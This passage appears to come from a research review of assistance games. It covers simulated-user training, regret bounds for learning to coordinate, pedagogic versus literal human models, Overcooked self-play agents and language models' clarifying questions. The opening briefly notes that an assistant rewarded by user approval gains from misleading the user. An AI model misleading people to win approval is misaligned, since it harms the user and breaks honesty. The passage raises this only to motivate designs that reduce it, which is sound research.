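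Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language-model assistants this way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a task description that only the user has. One language model would play the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests the code must pass. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on a task it can't see and the conversation could last many turns. It would also gain less from misleading the user, since the judge would assess whether the task was done, not whether she approved. If some of the tests were also hidden from her, the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs she hadn't noticed.

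The simulated user would then carry the assumptions that π_H carries in the block game. If she always answers questions patiently and states her wishes clearly, the assistant will learn to ask often and to take her words at face value. If she leaves out only details she doesn't care about, it will learn to treat silence about a detail as a sign of indifference. Comparing the simulated user's messages with those of real people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with blocks, would reveal some of the differences before anyone used the assistant. But if the real messages came from recordings of people using earlier assistants, the comparison would still miss the habits people form with the new one.

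## Learning to coordinate over repeated rounds

A person who uses the same assistant many times can learn its habits while the assistant learns hers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study whether two such learners can approach the best pair of policies without agreeing on it beforehand. They prove that the learners can do so up to a constant factor if both follow particular algorithms and the assistant sees the reward after each round.

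### The online assistance game

The game has T separate rounds. The goals θ₁, ..., θ_T are fixed before the first round and can change in any way from one round to the next. In round t, the human sees θₜ and acts, the assistant sees her action but not θₜ and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Because the human knows θₜ, she can also work out the reward for every other pair of actions, while the assistant learns only the reward for the pair they actually chose.

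A human policy h assigns an action to each θ, and an assistant policy r assigns a reply to each human action. If R(h, r; θ) is the reward they produce under θ, the *α-assistance regret* is

α · max over (h, r) of Σₜ R(h, r; θₜ) − Σₜ R(hₜ, rₜ; θₜ).

The first term is a share α of what the best fixed pair would have earned on the same goals, and the second is what the learners earned. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learners earn at least the share α.

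The block game fits this format if one adds 2 to every payoff and divides the result by 4. The payoffs 2, 0 and −2 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the optimal pair earns 1 in every round.

### From policies to sets of action pairs

With N goals, a planner that chose both policies, like the coordinator in the exact methods, would have to search |Aᴴ|^N · |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| pairs, or about a million in the kitchen with six recipes and four actions each for the human and the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first reduce the search to the assistant's policies by pairing each one with the human's best response to it, much as Malik and colleagues' pruned update does. There can still be far too many policies to search. With twenty actions on each side, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

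The next step is to write the assistant's policy as a set S of action pairs, one for each human action. In the block game, "always reply side" becomes the set {(side, side), (top, side)}, with the human's move first in each pair. The value of a set under θ is the reward of its best pair:

V_θ(S) = max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of R(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

This function is *monotone*, meaning that adding a pair never lowers it. It is also *submodular*, meaning that a new pair never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, if the human wants B, the pair (top, side) adds 1 to an empty set but only 0.5 to a set that already contains (side, side).

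The planner uses a method from Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. For a given θ, rank all action pairs by reward and let ρ_k be the k-th highest reward, with zero after the last. Then

V_θ(S) = Σ_k (ρ_k − ρ_{k+1}) · min{1, number of the k best pairs in S}.

Each term adds one step of reward if S contains any of the k best pairs. Instead of choosing one reply to each human action, the planner now gives the possible replies weights that sum to 1, and each term uses the total weight of the k best pairs instead of the number of them in S. This makes the value a concave function, which has no local peaks to get stuck on, so standard methods can adjust the weights a little after every round. The planner then draws a policy at random according to the weights.

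The factor 1 − 1/e comes from this draw. Suppose k pairs would satisfy the human equally well, each starts with a different human action, and each has weight 1/k. The weights sum to 1, so she counts as fully satisfied in the fractional value. But if the planner draws the replies independently, it misses all k pairs with probability (1 − 1/k)^k. This is 25% for two pairs and 30% for three, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. On average, the drawn policy therefore keeps at least 63% of the fractional value. The best fractional value is at least as high as the best actual policy's value, so the planner can guarantee a 1 − 1/e share of the latter, with a regret that grows only as |Aᴴ|·√(T log |Aᴿ|).

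### Why no fast method can promise more

Suppose the human can only press one of k buttons, the assistant can cook any of many dishes, and each dish satisfies some of her possible wishes. The buttons only inform the assistant, which can assign one dish to each button. Finding the best pair of policies therefore means choosing the k dishes that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the maximum coverage problem, with dishes as sets and wishes as elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which some k sets cover every element from cases in which no k sets cover noticeably more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the elements.

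We could use a learner that guaranteed a larger share to tell these cases apart, by running it on randomly drawn wishes and checking whether any pair of policies it produces scores above the threshold. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/e with regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and grows as T raised to a power below 1. RP is the class of problems for which a fast randomized algorithm never returns yes wrongly and returns yes at least half the time when yes is correct.

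The human in this proof is perfectly rational and tells the assistant as much as her buttons allow, so the difficulty doesn't come from human error.

A share of 63% can also be a weak guarantee. In the block game with b = 0.1, the literal human and the robot that models her correctly earn 1.8 out of 2, or 0.95 after rescaling, which already exceeds the guaranteed share even though a better pair exists. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which pair is best, but it makes the guarantee easier to meet. In a game this small, the planner can instead compare all four assistant policies and aim for α = 1.

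### The human inside the maximum

The maximum in V_θ models the human as rational. As in the pruned update, she chooses her best response to a policy she knows.

If the human is instead Boltzmann-rational, adding an option can lower the value, so the function is no longer monotone. This happens in the block game with the original payoffs and β = 1. The human wants A. When she can only place her block at the side, and the robot replies "side", the reward is 2. When she can also place it on top, where the same reply earns 0, a flawless human would ignore the new option. This one chooses it by mistake 12% of the time, which lowers the average reward to 1.76.

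It isn't submodular either. If she had a third move that also earned 0, the average would fall to 1.57. The first useless option lowers the average by 0.24 and the next one by only 0.19, but submodularity would require the second drop to be at least as large as the first.

Whether the value of a recommendation list remains submodular depends on the kind of error users make. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, analysed users who choose an item from a list, where the list's value is the value of the item chosen. If the user picks each inferior item with the same small probability, the value remains submodular, although adding a useless item can lower it. With Boltzmann errors, it does not remain submodular. The paper also derives a limit on how much Boltzmann errors can reduce a list's value, so a planner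 that ignores these errors may still do well if they are small.

Errors that depend on the right answer can be much worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who must pick a label from a list that a computer has narrowed down. In one example, the expert is right 40% of the time if the list contains only the first label, 34% if it also contains the second, and 44% if it contains all three. The paper proves that approximating the best list within any factor smaller than the number of labels is NP-hard. A list with only the most probable label already achieves that factor, so essentially no better guarantee is possible for a fast method. This theorem doesn't transfer directly to assistance games, where the human keeps all her actions and the assistant decides what each one leads to. But it means one can't expect the 63%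 guarantee to hold for an arbitrary model of human error.

### A human who leads and an assistant that follows

In the actual game nobody controls both players, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give each player an algorithm. The human runs the planner privately on the goals she has had so far. Each round, the planner produces a policy for each player, and she follows hers as if the assistant were already following the other. She doesn't react to the assistant's actual replies. The assistant has to learn its half of the plan by finding out which replies earn the most.

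Their combined regret is at most

planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret over S segments + δT,

where the planner changes its plan at most S times with probability at least 1 − δ. *Tracking regret* compares the assistant's reward with that of the best sequence of S fixed policies, one for each segment of the game. To get this bound, one adds and subtracts the reward that the planner's own pair would have earned. The first term is then the planner's distance from the best pair, and the second covers the rounds in which the assistant hasn't yet caught up. The human's algorithm therefore needs *stability*, meaning few changes of plan, and the assistant's needs *adaptivity*, meaning that it recovers quickly after each change.

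An ordinary planner would change its policy too often, because it adjusts its weights after every round and because a new random draw can produce a different policy even when the weights stay the same. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an optimiser that usually keeps its previous weights, and they generate the random numbers for the draw once and reuse them. The number of policy changes then grows roughly as √T over T rounds.

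The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action. When the human places a block at the side, the "side" learner picks the reply and updates on the reward, while the "top" learner does nothing. Each learner can run Fixed-Share, a 1998 algorithm that shifts weight towards replies that have produced high rewards but always leaves some weight on the others so that it can switch later. With S segments, the assistant's tracking regret grows roughly as √(TS). Since S is about √T, the regret grows as √(T·√T) = T^(3/4), which is the rate for the whole system, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of actions.

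This procedure can lead the pair out of the trap in the block game. Suppose b is 0.1 and the assistant has learned from a literal human to answer "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". The human's planner compares the four assistant policies and selects "always side", so she starts at the side for A and on top for B. With the assistant's current replies, this change does not lower her reward, but the assistant's "side" learner now receives only rounds in which she wants A. In those rounds "top" earns 0 and "side" earns 2, so the learner switches to "side". The two then earn 2 in every round. Rival conventions, as in the lava example, cause no deadlock either, because her planner picks one and the assistant learns it from the rewards.

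Most of the time goes to the assistant catching up, and the human can shorten this if the two agree on a code in advance. They first draw a random string of human actions to serve as an alarm, long enough that she is unlikely to play it by accident. Whenever her plan changes, she plays the alarm and then a second string that encodes the assistant's new policy. For a million rounds of the block game, the alarm takes 40 moves and the policy takes two, so she spends 42 rounds placing blocks as signals instead of building what she wants.

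With this code, the regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds at this rate, and sixteen times as many at the slower rate. Whether a pair can reach the faster rate without a code is an open question.

Both bounds are loose for small numbers of rounds. If the unstated constants were 1, the bound for the block game would rule nothing out until about two million rounds with the code and 260 million without it. Real learners would probably need far fewer rounds, since the bounds cover the worst case, but the theorems guarantee nothing for the number of interactions one person has with an assistant.

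### What the assistant has to see

The assistant's algorithm contains no human model. It doesn't need the prior over goals or even the reward function, only its own list of actions and the reward after each round. Observing the reward is a strong assumption, because the robot in the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined can learn only from the person's actions. If it could observe the reward, it would often have little need to interpret those actions. For example, an office robot that made ninety staples and saw a reward of 75 could calculate that θ is 1/6. A designer could ask the person to rate each round, but then the assistant would need to know how her ratings relate to what she wants.

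*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* covers the opposite case, in which only the human sees the rewards. Each round, she requests one of the options she is still learning about, and the robot decides which to carry out. Because the robot can't see the rewards, it has to rely on assumptions about how she chooses. If she most often requests the option with the best average so far, the robot can bring the average regret to zero by trying every option occasionally and otherwise following her most frequent request. Without these trials, the pair can settle on a bad option forever, because she never finds out that another is better.

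Her requests can even reveal the rewards completely. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and she repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0. This is a poor strategy for someone choosing alone, since she leaves even the best option whenever it gives a 0. But a robot that knows her rule can infer the last reward from each request and do as well as the best learner that sees the rewards directly.

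### When the human does not follow her algorithm

The 63% guarantee applies only if the human runs a submodular planner, and few people will do that in their heads. If the human always presses the same button, for example, the assistant can only serve one dish, whatever she wants.

The bound on the assistant's tracking regret still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on how the human chooses her actions. In the long run, the assistant earns nearly as much as the best fixed policy would have earned with the actions she took, and it can follow occasional changes in her behaviour. With the literal human and b = 0.1, it learns to earn 1.8. Learning removes the misspecification loss without any model of her, but it doesn't recover the 0.2 that they lose because she doesn't signal her goal.

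This guarantee means less if she adapts to the assistant. Suppose she would start on top for B once she noticed that the assistant always replies "side". To show her this, the assistant would have to keep replying "side", and they would earn 1.1 a round instead of 1.8 until she caught on, and 2 after that. If she needed ten rounds to notice, they would make up the loss after another 35. But ordinary regret takes her actions as given and compares only the assistant's replies to them, so an assistant that stays at 1.8 forever has no regret.

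*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With its payoffs, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up betraying each other and earn 0.2 a round each, while two who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6. The paper proposes a different measure of regret, which compares a player's result with what another strategy would have earned once the other players had responded to it. No algorithm can keep this regret low in general, so the paper limits how strongly the players' strategies can depend on the distant past.

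The person's goals may also depend on what the assistant does. She may want a repair, for example, because the assistant has just broken something. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that all the goals are fixed in advance, and they prove that some such assumption is necessary. In a game with three goals and two signals, an adversary who picks each goal after seeing the earlier rounds can hold any two learners to a success rate of one half, while the best fixed pair of strategies would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. The learners randomise independently, so there is always some goal that they will fail to communicate at least half the time. The proof of the 63% guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary user whose goals depend on what the assistant did, even though she isn't an adversary.

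Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner is sure to cooperate with some fixed strategy. An algorithm must therefore make assumptions about how its partner adapts, and they suggest assuming that the partner adapts only in rational ways. To teach a person its habits, an assistant needs a model of how she learns, even if it can learn to respond to her current behaviour without one.

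## When the human does not know how the robot will respond

A person who has just met a robot hasn't had time to learn how it responds. She may try to teach it anyway, or she may just do the task, and the robot has to guess which. A pragmatic robot reads signals into moves she made for other reasons if she isn't teaching, while a literal robot misses part of the lesson if she is.

### Four pairings in the block game

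Suppose b, the prior probability of goal A, is 0.2. The literal human starts at the side if she wants A and picks the side or the top at random if she wants B. The pedagogic human starts at the side for A and at the top for B. The literal robot picks the top if the human started at the side, and the side if she started at the top. The pragmatic robot always picks the side.

| Robot | Human | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B | Average |
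| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

The literal robot earns 1.6 with both humans because it completes B wherever the human puts her block. With the pragmatic robot, where she puts her block determines the shape. She always gets the shape she wants if she knows this, but if she doesn't, she gets the wrong shape half the time when she wants B.

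Which robot is better therefore depends on how many users teach. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with a pedagogic human and 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b with a literal one. If a share p of users is pedagogic, it averages 2p + (1 + b)(1 − p), while the literal robot averages 2(1 − b) whoever turns up. The pragmatic robot is better when

p > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b),

which is one half at b = 0.2. This threshold falls quickly as A becomes more likely, because the two possible misspecification losses move in opposite directions.

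| Prior probability of A | Literal robot's loss with a pedagogic human (2b) | Pragmatic robot's loss with a literal human (1 − 3b) | Share of pedagogic users above which the pragmatic robot is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 14% |

When b is at least 1/3, both robots always answer "side", so it doesn't matter which one the designer chooses. When b is lower, knowing how real people behave would help the designer choose. The speakers in Franke and Degen's language experiment picked the unambiguous message 82% of the time. If people who want B started on top that often, the pragmatic robot would earn 1.71 at b = 0.2, slightly more than the literal robot.

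A human who expects the wrong behavior from a robot can do worse than one who expects nothing. Suppose the human is used to an assistant that always put its block on top. Her best first move with that assistant was "side" for either goal, and she still plays it with the pragmatic robot. She then gets A whenever she wants it but never gets B, so she averages 0.4, compared with 1.2 for the literal human, who expects nothing.

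### Simulated cooks and twelve real ones

Malik and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their cooking task, which had three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated four types of human, each either pedagogic or literal and either rational or noisy (Boltzmann-rational). They also trained one robot for each type of human and tested every pairing. Each entry is the share of trials that ended with the right meal.

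| Actual human | Robot expects rational pedagogic | Robot expects noisy pedagogic | Robot expects rational literal | Robot expects noisy literal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.94 |
| Noisy pedagogic | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.91 |
| Rational literal | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Noisy literal | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.41 |
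| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

The human's behaviour made far more difference than the robot's model of her. Averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.94 across the four humans, but only from 0.66 to 0.77 across the four robots. With every robot, a pedagogic human who made mistakes did better than a literal human who made none.

The noisy literal human gets the right meal 48.4% of the time with the robot that expects her, and 35.7% of the time with the robot that expects a rational pedagogic human. The optimal pair always succeeds, so with the second robot she falls 64.3 percentage points short. Her own behaviour accounts for 51.6 of those points, about four fifths, because they are missing even when the robot has the right model. The other 12.7 points are misspecification loss.

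This split assumes that the matched robot is a best response to the human, which may not always have been quite true. No robot can beat a true best response on average, yet with the rational literal human, the robot that expects a rational pedagogic human succeeded 74.3% of the time and the matched robot only 69.8%. With the noisy pedagogic human, another robot also beat the matched one, but only by 97.2% to 96.9%. The planner may have missed the best policy, or the difference may arise because planners maximise discounted reward while the table counts correct meals.

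The 4.5-point gap may also be due to chance. Malik and colleagues report a spread of between 0.43 and 0.50 for every entry below 0.8. A single trial that can only succeed or fail varies by roughly that much, so the spreads are little help in judging how precise the averages are. A gap of this size could easily be luck after a hundred trials per entry, but it would be hard to dismiss after several thousand.

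The robot that assumes a rational literal human understood both pedagogic humans about as well as the pragmatic robots did. This is probably because it rules out every recipe that a flawless cook would have started differently, so it can use a well-chosen hint without modelling it as a hint. The robot that assumes a noisy literal human treats the same hint as a possible slip, and it failed about a quarter of the time. Pedagogic humans again did much better in a larger run with five levels of rationality, each with and without a bias towards waiting.

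Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve people, which they call "very preliminary". Each participant cooked four meals with each of two virtual robots, a "student" that expected teaching and an "observer" that expected a literal human. The experimenters told participants which robot expected to be taught and which would learn by watching. For each meal, they assigned a recipe at random from a set of two to five recipes. Overall, the student was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with up to four recipes, and the student did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student.

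Because the participants knew which robot would treat their actions as teaching, the pilot doesn't show whether people teach a robot they know nothing about. The labels may also have influenced the ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one explained that she always tried to eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as she could. If most of them taught both robots, the study mostly paired the robots with pedagogic humans, with whom a correctly modelled pragmatic robot can't do worse than a literal one, and barely tested the riskier pairing of a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The result for five recipes is also based on only twelve meals per robot, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds.

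Larger experiments show how much people change their behavior when asked to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had sixty people move through a grid to one of three goals. Half only had to reach the goal, and half had to show a partner where it was. When one route pointed to the goal more clearly than another, the teachers took the clearer route in 1.8 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

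In a second experiment, sixty people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who had no one to teach mostly took the efficient route. Those who were teaching wandered over the safe colours to show that they were safe, and they returned to squares they had already visited about fourteen times as often as the other people did. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every demonstration as an ordinary attempt to earn reward, learned the rewards better from the teachers. Someone who doesn't realise that her robot is learning would presumably take the efficient route, like the people who had no one to teach.

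### Is literal interpretation safer?

Milli and Dragan argue that a designer who can't tell whether people will teach should make the robot literal. They start from a theorem about any game with a shared payoff, which may be reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Write h₀ and r₀ for the literal human and robot, h₁ for the pedagogic human and r₁ for the pragmatic robot. Then

V(h₁, r₁) ≥ V(h₁, r₀) ≥ V(h₀, r₀) ≥ V(h₀, r₁).

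The proof needs two premises. The first is that each robot is a best response to the human it expects. So the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one with a pedagogic human, which gives the first inequality, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one with a literal human, which gives the last. The second premise is that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, which gives the middle inequality. She may be irrational in any way, as long as her attempts to teach don't make things worse. Mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one therefore leads to a lower payoff than the opposite mistake.

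In the block game at b = 0.2, the four values are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2, which satisfy the theorem. But the theorem gives the advice less support than it seems to, because it compares a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human to a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human, so both the robot and the human change. A designer can choose only the robot, and so needs to compare the two robots with the same person.

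At b = 0.3, the values are 2, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3. The order still holds, but the literal robot scores 0.6 lower than the pragmatic one with pedagogic users and only 0.1 higher with literal users. The kitchen results are similar if both robots expect a noisy human. The values are 0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409, again in the predicted order. The pragmatic robot scores 21.7 points higher than the literal one with pedagogic users and only 7.5 points lower with literal users, so it does better on average if more than about a quarter of users are pedagogic.

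The theorem does support choosing the literal robot based on the worst case. Both robots do worst with the literal human, and with her the literal robot does at least as well as the other. This argument is sound for a designer who cares more about the worst pairing than about the average. Other designers need an estimate of how many users teach.

Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people is a bigger problem for the pragmatic robot, because it casts doubt on the premise that this robot is a best response to people who teach. They took the demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles, where each of three colours could be safe or carry a penalty, and had both robots guess which of the eight combinations was true. Their pedagogic model assumes that a person maximises her own reward plus a bonus for every increase in a literal robot's belief in the true combination. The model's settings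 came from earlier work, which had chosen them to match these demonstrations.

The pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as expected. It was designed for people who were teaching and should have done better with them than the literal robot. Instead it did slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. It outperformed the literal robot when simulated humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was how real teachers departed from that model.

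Some of the teachers hardly taught. The literal model described 89.7% of the non-teachers better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model described only 70.0% of the teachers better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and plain task execution from one action to the next. An even split between the two fitted the teachers best overall, but individuals differed widely. Simulating those differences also lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%. Variation in how much people taught therefore explains a drop of about ten points, which would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead of the literal one. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could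 not identify.

Giving the robot the better-fitting mixture as its human model made no difference. Milli and Dragan point out that a model that predicts actions better can be worse for inferring goals. They prove this with a set of nine observations in which one goal occurs twice as often as the other. A model that matches the frequency of every action under each goal gives the true goals of the ambiguous actions a joint probability of 0.125, while a cruder model gives them 0.148.

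That example depends on a wrong prior. Both models treat the goals as equally likely, and the cruder model's errors happen to compensate for that. But the same thing can happen with the right prior if both models are imperfect. In the block game, a model might predict her moves well because it is right about whether she puts her block to the left or right of the tower, but still infer her goal badly because it is wrong about how often she starts on top when she wants B.

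These results come from one task and measure correct guesses rather than reward. The participants also believed they were teaching another person. They never saw what the learner inferred from a demonstration, so they couldn't adjust their teaching in response.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They support this with calculations but no data from people. They are right about control in the block game, where her block decides the shape only with the pragmatic robot. With the literal robot, her move makes no difference to the result, so the 1.6 stays steady and she cannot correct the robot.

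A robot can be responsive in its moves or in its beliefs. Only the literal robot changes its move when the human changes hers. The pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, but its belief responds more strongly to her. When she places a block at the side, its belief in A rises from 0.2 to 1, while the literal robot's rises only to 0.33. If the human is literal, the justified belief is 0.33.

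A person also benefits from control only if she discovers it. As in the repeated game, a literal user earns less with the pragmatic robot until she notices how it works, so the literal robot is the better choice if she will use the machine only once.

Lazarski and Fisac suggest that she may not need time to learn. They describe the code in the block game as a focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, as strangers might choose noon for a meeting. The teachers who took the clearer route to a goal give this idea some support, but they knew they were teaching.

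### Agents that trained with copies of themselves

An exact solver computes a robot policy and a human policy that fit each other, but the robot then works with a real person, who may not follow the computed human policy. *Self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, creates the same problem. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested how agents trained this way perform with people in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Both players know the goal, so this isn't an assistance game, but each still has to predict what the other will do.

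Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues argue that competition hides the problem with expecting the other player to play too well, because a program gains when an opponent plays worse than it expects. When a partner plays worse than expected, both players lose. In their example, an agent that expects an optimal partner aims for a joint reward of 8 but gets 1, the worst result available.

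They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, divided the recordings into two halves, and trained an imitation of human play on each half. A new agent practiced with one imitation, and the other served as the simulated human in the tests. They also trained a reference agent directly with the simulated human. Comparing scores nearly separates the two parts of the shortfall. The reference agent and the simulated human score lower than two self-play agents together, mostly because of her own limitations. If another agent does worse with her than the reference agent does, the difference comes mostly from its wrong expectations of her.

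Self-play agents did very well with each other but badly with the simulated human, often no better than an agent that merely imitated people. The agent trained with the practice imitation came much closer to the reference agent. But using a human model can also do harm. A planning program that relied on the practice imitation often got stuck in loops with the simulated human, because it treated slightly wrong predictions as correct.

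Carroll and colleagues then assigned each of sixty people to one of three agents. The agent trained with a model that imitated people scored significantly higher overall than both the self-play agent and one trained with a group of other agents. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level in the other two, even though the model predicted real players much less well than simulated ones. AssistanceZero, trained in a similar way, later helped real builders.

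The self-play agents seem to have failed because they followed conventions that people did not share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk clockwise on some stretches and counterclockwise on others. People had no such rule, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

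The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapted. Self-play agents always carried soup out of one small kitchen by the same route, and players learned to keep out of the way. This made up for some of the agents' faulty expectations, but it took effort that the score doesn't include. The agent trained with the imitation couldn't take advantage of this learning because its practice partner never learned.

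### Unfamiliar partners

Researchers call cooperation between partners who have never met *zero-shot coordination*. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes it as a problem of choosing among several good equilibria without talking first, as the two lava codes illustrate. The paper still lists building agents that reliably follow human-compatible conventions as an open problem, seven years after the experiment by Carroll and colleagues.

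Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn the general habits that people use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that this variety isn't enough in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained self-play agents in a game where two players must meet at one of two places, whose positions kept changing. The agents coped well with new positions but much less well with new partners. In the cooking game, agents trained in thousands of varied kitchens still formed private conventions, and in the ring-shaped kitchen some set off clockwise and others counterclockwise.

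Zhang and colleagues trained a new agent with several partners that followed these conflicting conventions, and with less skilled versions of those partners from earlier in their training. The new agent practised in varied kitchens and saw no recordings of human play. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner. Then 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. It achieved the highest scores, and players rated it the most adaptable.

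This weakens the case that an agent needs human data to work with people. Practice with a varied enough set of artificial partners may be sufficient, as Carroll and colleagues had themselves suggested. But none of the five rivals had practised with an imitation of human players, so the study doesn't show whether that works better or worse than practice with varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested another way of varying partners, in a study with forty people, and found that scores with humans were still generally lower than scores between agents. It attributes this to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

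Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill from their agent's internal state, and the estimates for human players loosely followed how much experience the players reported. With a weak partner, the agent concentrated on finishing one soup by itself, and with a strong one it relied on the partner to help fill the pots. It had learned little about what a particular partner intended. Such an agent could probably distinguish a careful person from a careless one, but it might not notice when a person was trying to tell it something.

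Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this second ability in three language models from 2025. Two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, gave instructions for building with coloured blocks, and both sometimes left out a colour or a number. Pia left out a detail only when the listener could safely assume it matched the previous structure. That assumption was wrong for eight of Lisa's twelve incomplete instructions. After each attempt the model saw the intended structure, so it could learn which speaker to trust.

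A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Under this scoring, asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one quarter. A listener who has understood both speakers should therefore never question Pia and always question Lisa when something is missing, but none of the models did this.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
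| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate test without questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported clearly lower confidence when Lisa left something out than when Pia did, so they had detected at least part of the difference. But they didn't use it to decide when to ask. People who did the same task and asked at least one question asked in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody ever answered them.

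## When the human makes random or systematic errors

People also make mistakes with a robot whose habits they know well. Suppose the pedagogic human in the block game means to start at the side for A and on top for B, but puts her block in the other place with probability ε. The pragmatic robot assumes she never slips, and it always answers "side". Whichever goal she has, they earn 2 when she places her block as intended and 0 when she doesn't, which is 2(1 − ε) on average. When b is below 1/3, the literal robot completes B whatever she does, so her mistakes make no difference and they earn 2(1 − b) on average.

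A robot that knows ε does at least as well as either. After a block on top, "side" is the better reply under both goals. After a block at the side, either she wants A and placed it correctly, which has probability b(1 − ε), or she wants B and slipped, which has probability (1 − b)ε. The robot should answer "side" if

b(1 − ε) > (1 − b)ε, which simplifies to b > ε.

Its response changes exactly at ε = b, and it earns 2(1 − min(ε, b)). With b = 0.1, this gives:

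| Her error rate ε | Justified belief in A after "side" | Robot that ignores errors | Literal robot | Robot that knows ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.96 | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The robot that ignores errors is certain of A after "side" in every row. At ε = 0.02 it is overconfident but still makes the right move, so the error in its model causes no loss. The misspecification loss is 2(ε − b) when ε exceeds b, and zero otherwise. The human model therefore has to be more accurate when her request is more unusual. If only one person in a hundred wants A, an error rate of 2% is enough to make a slip the more likely explanation for a block at the side.

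The robot only needs to know whether ε is above or below b. Expecting too many errors also causes a loss. With b = 0.1, a robot that assumes ε = 0.2 when the true value is 0.02 earns 1.8 instead of 1.96. This loss can never exceed 2b, while the loss from expecting too few errors grows with ε. But the loss from expecting too many errors falls entirely on the people who want A, because the cautious robot never builds A for them.

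### How many errors the robot should expect

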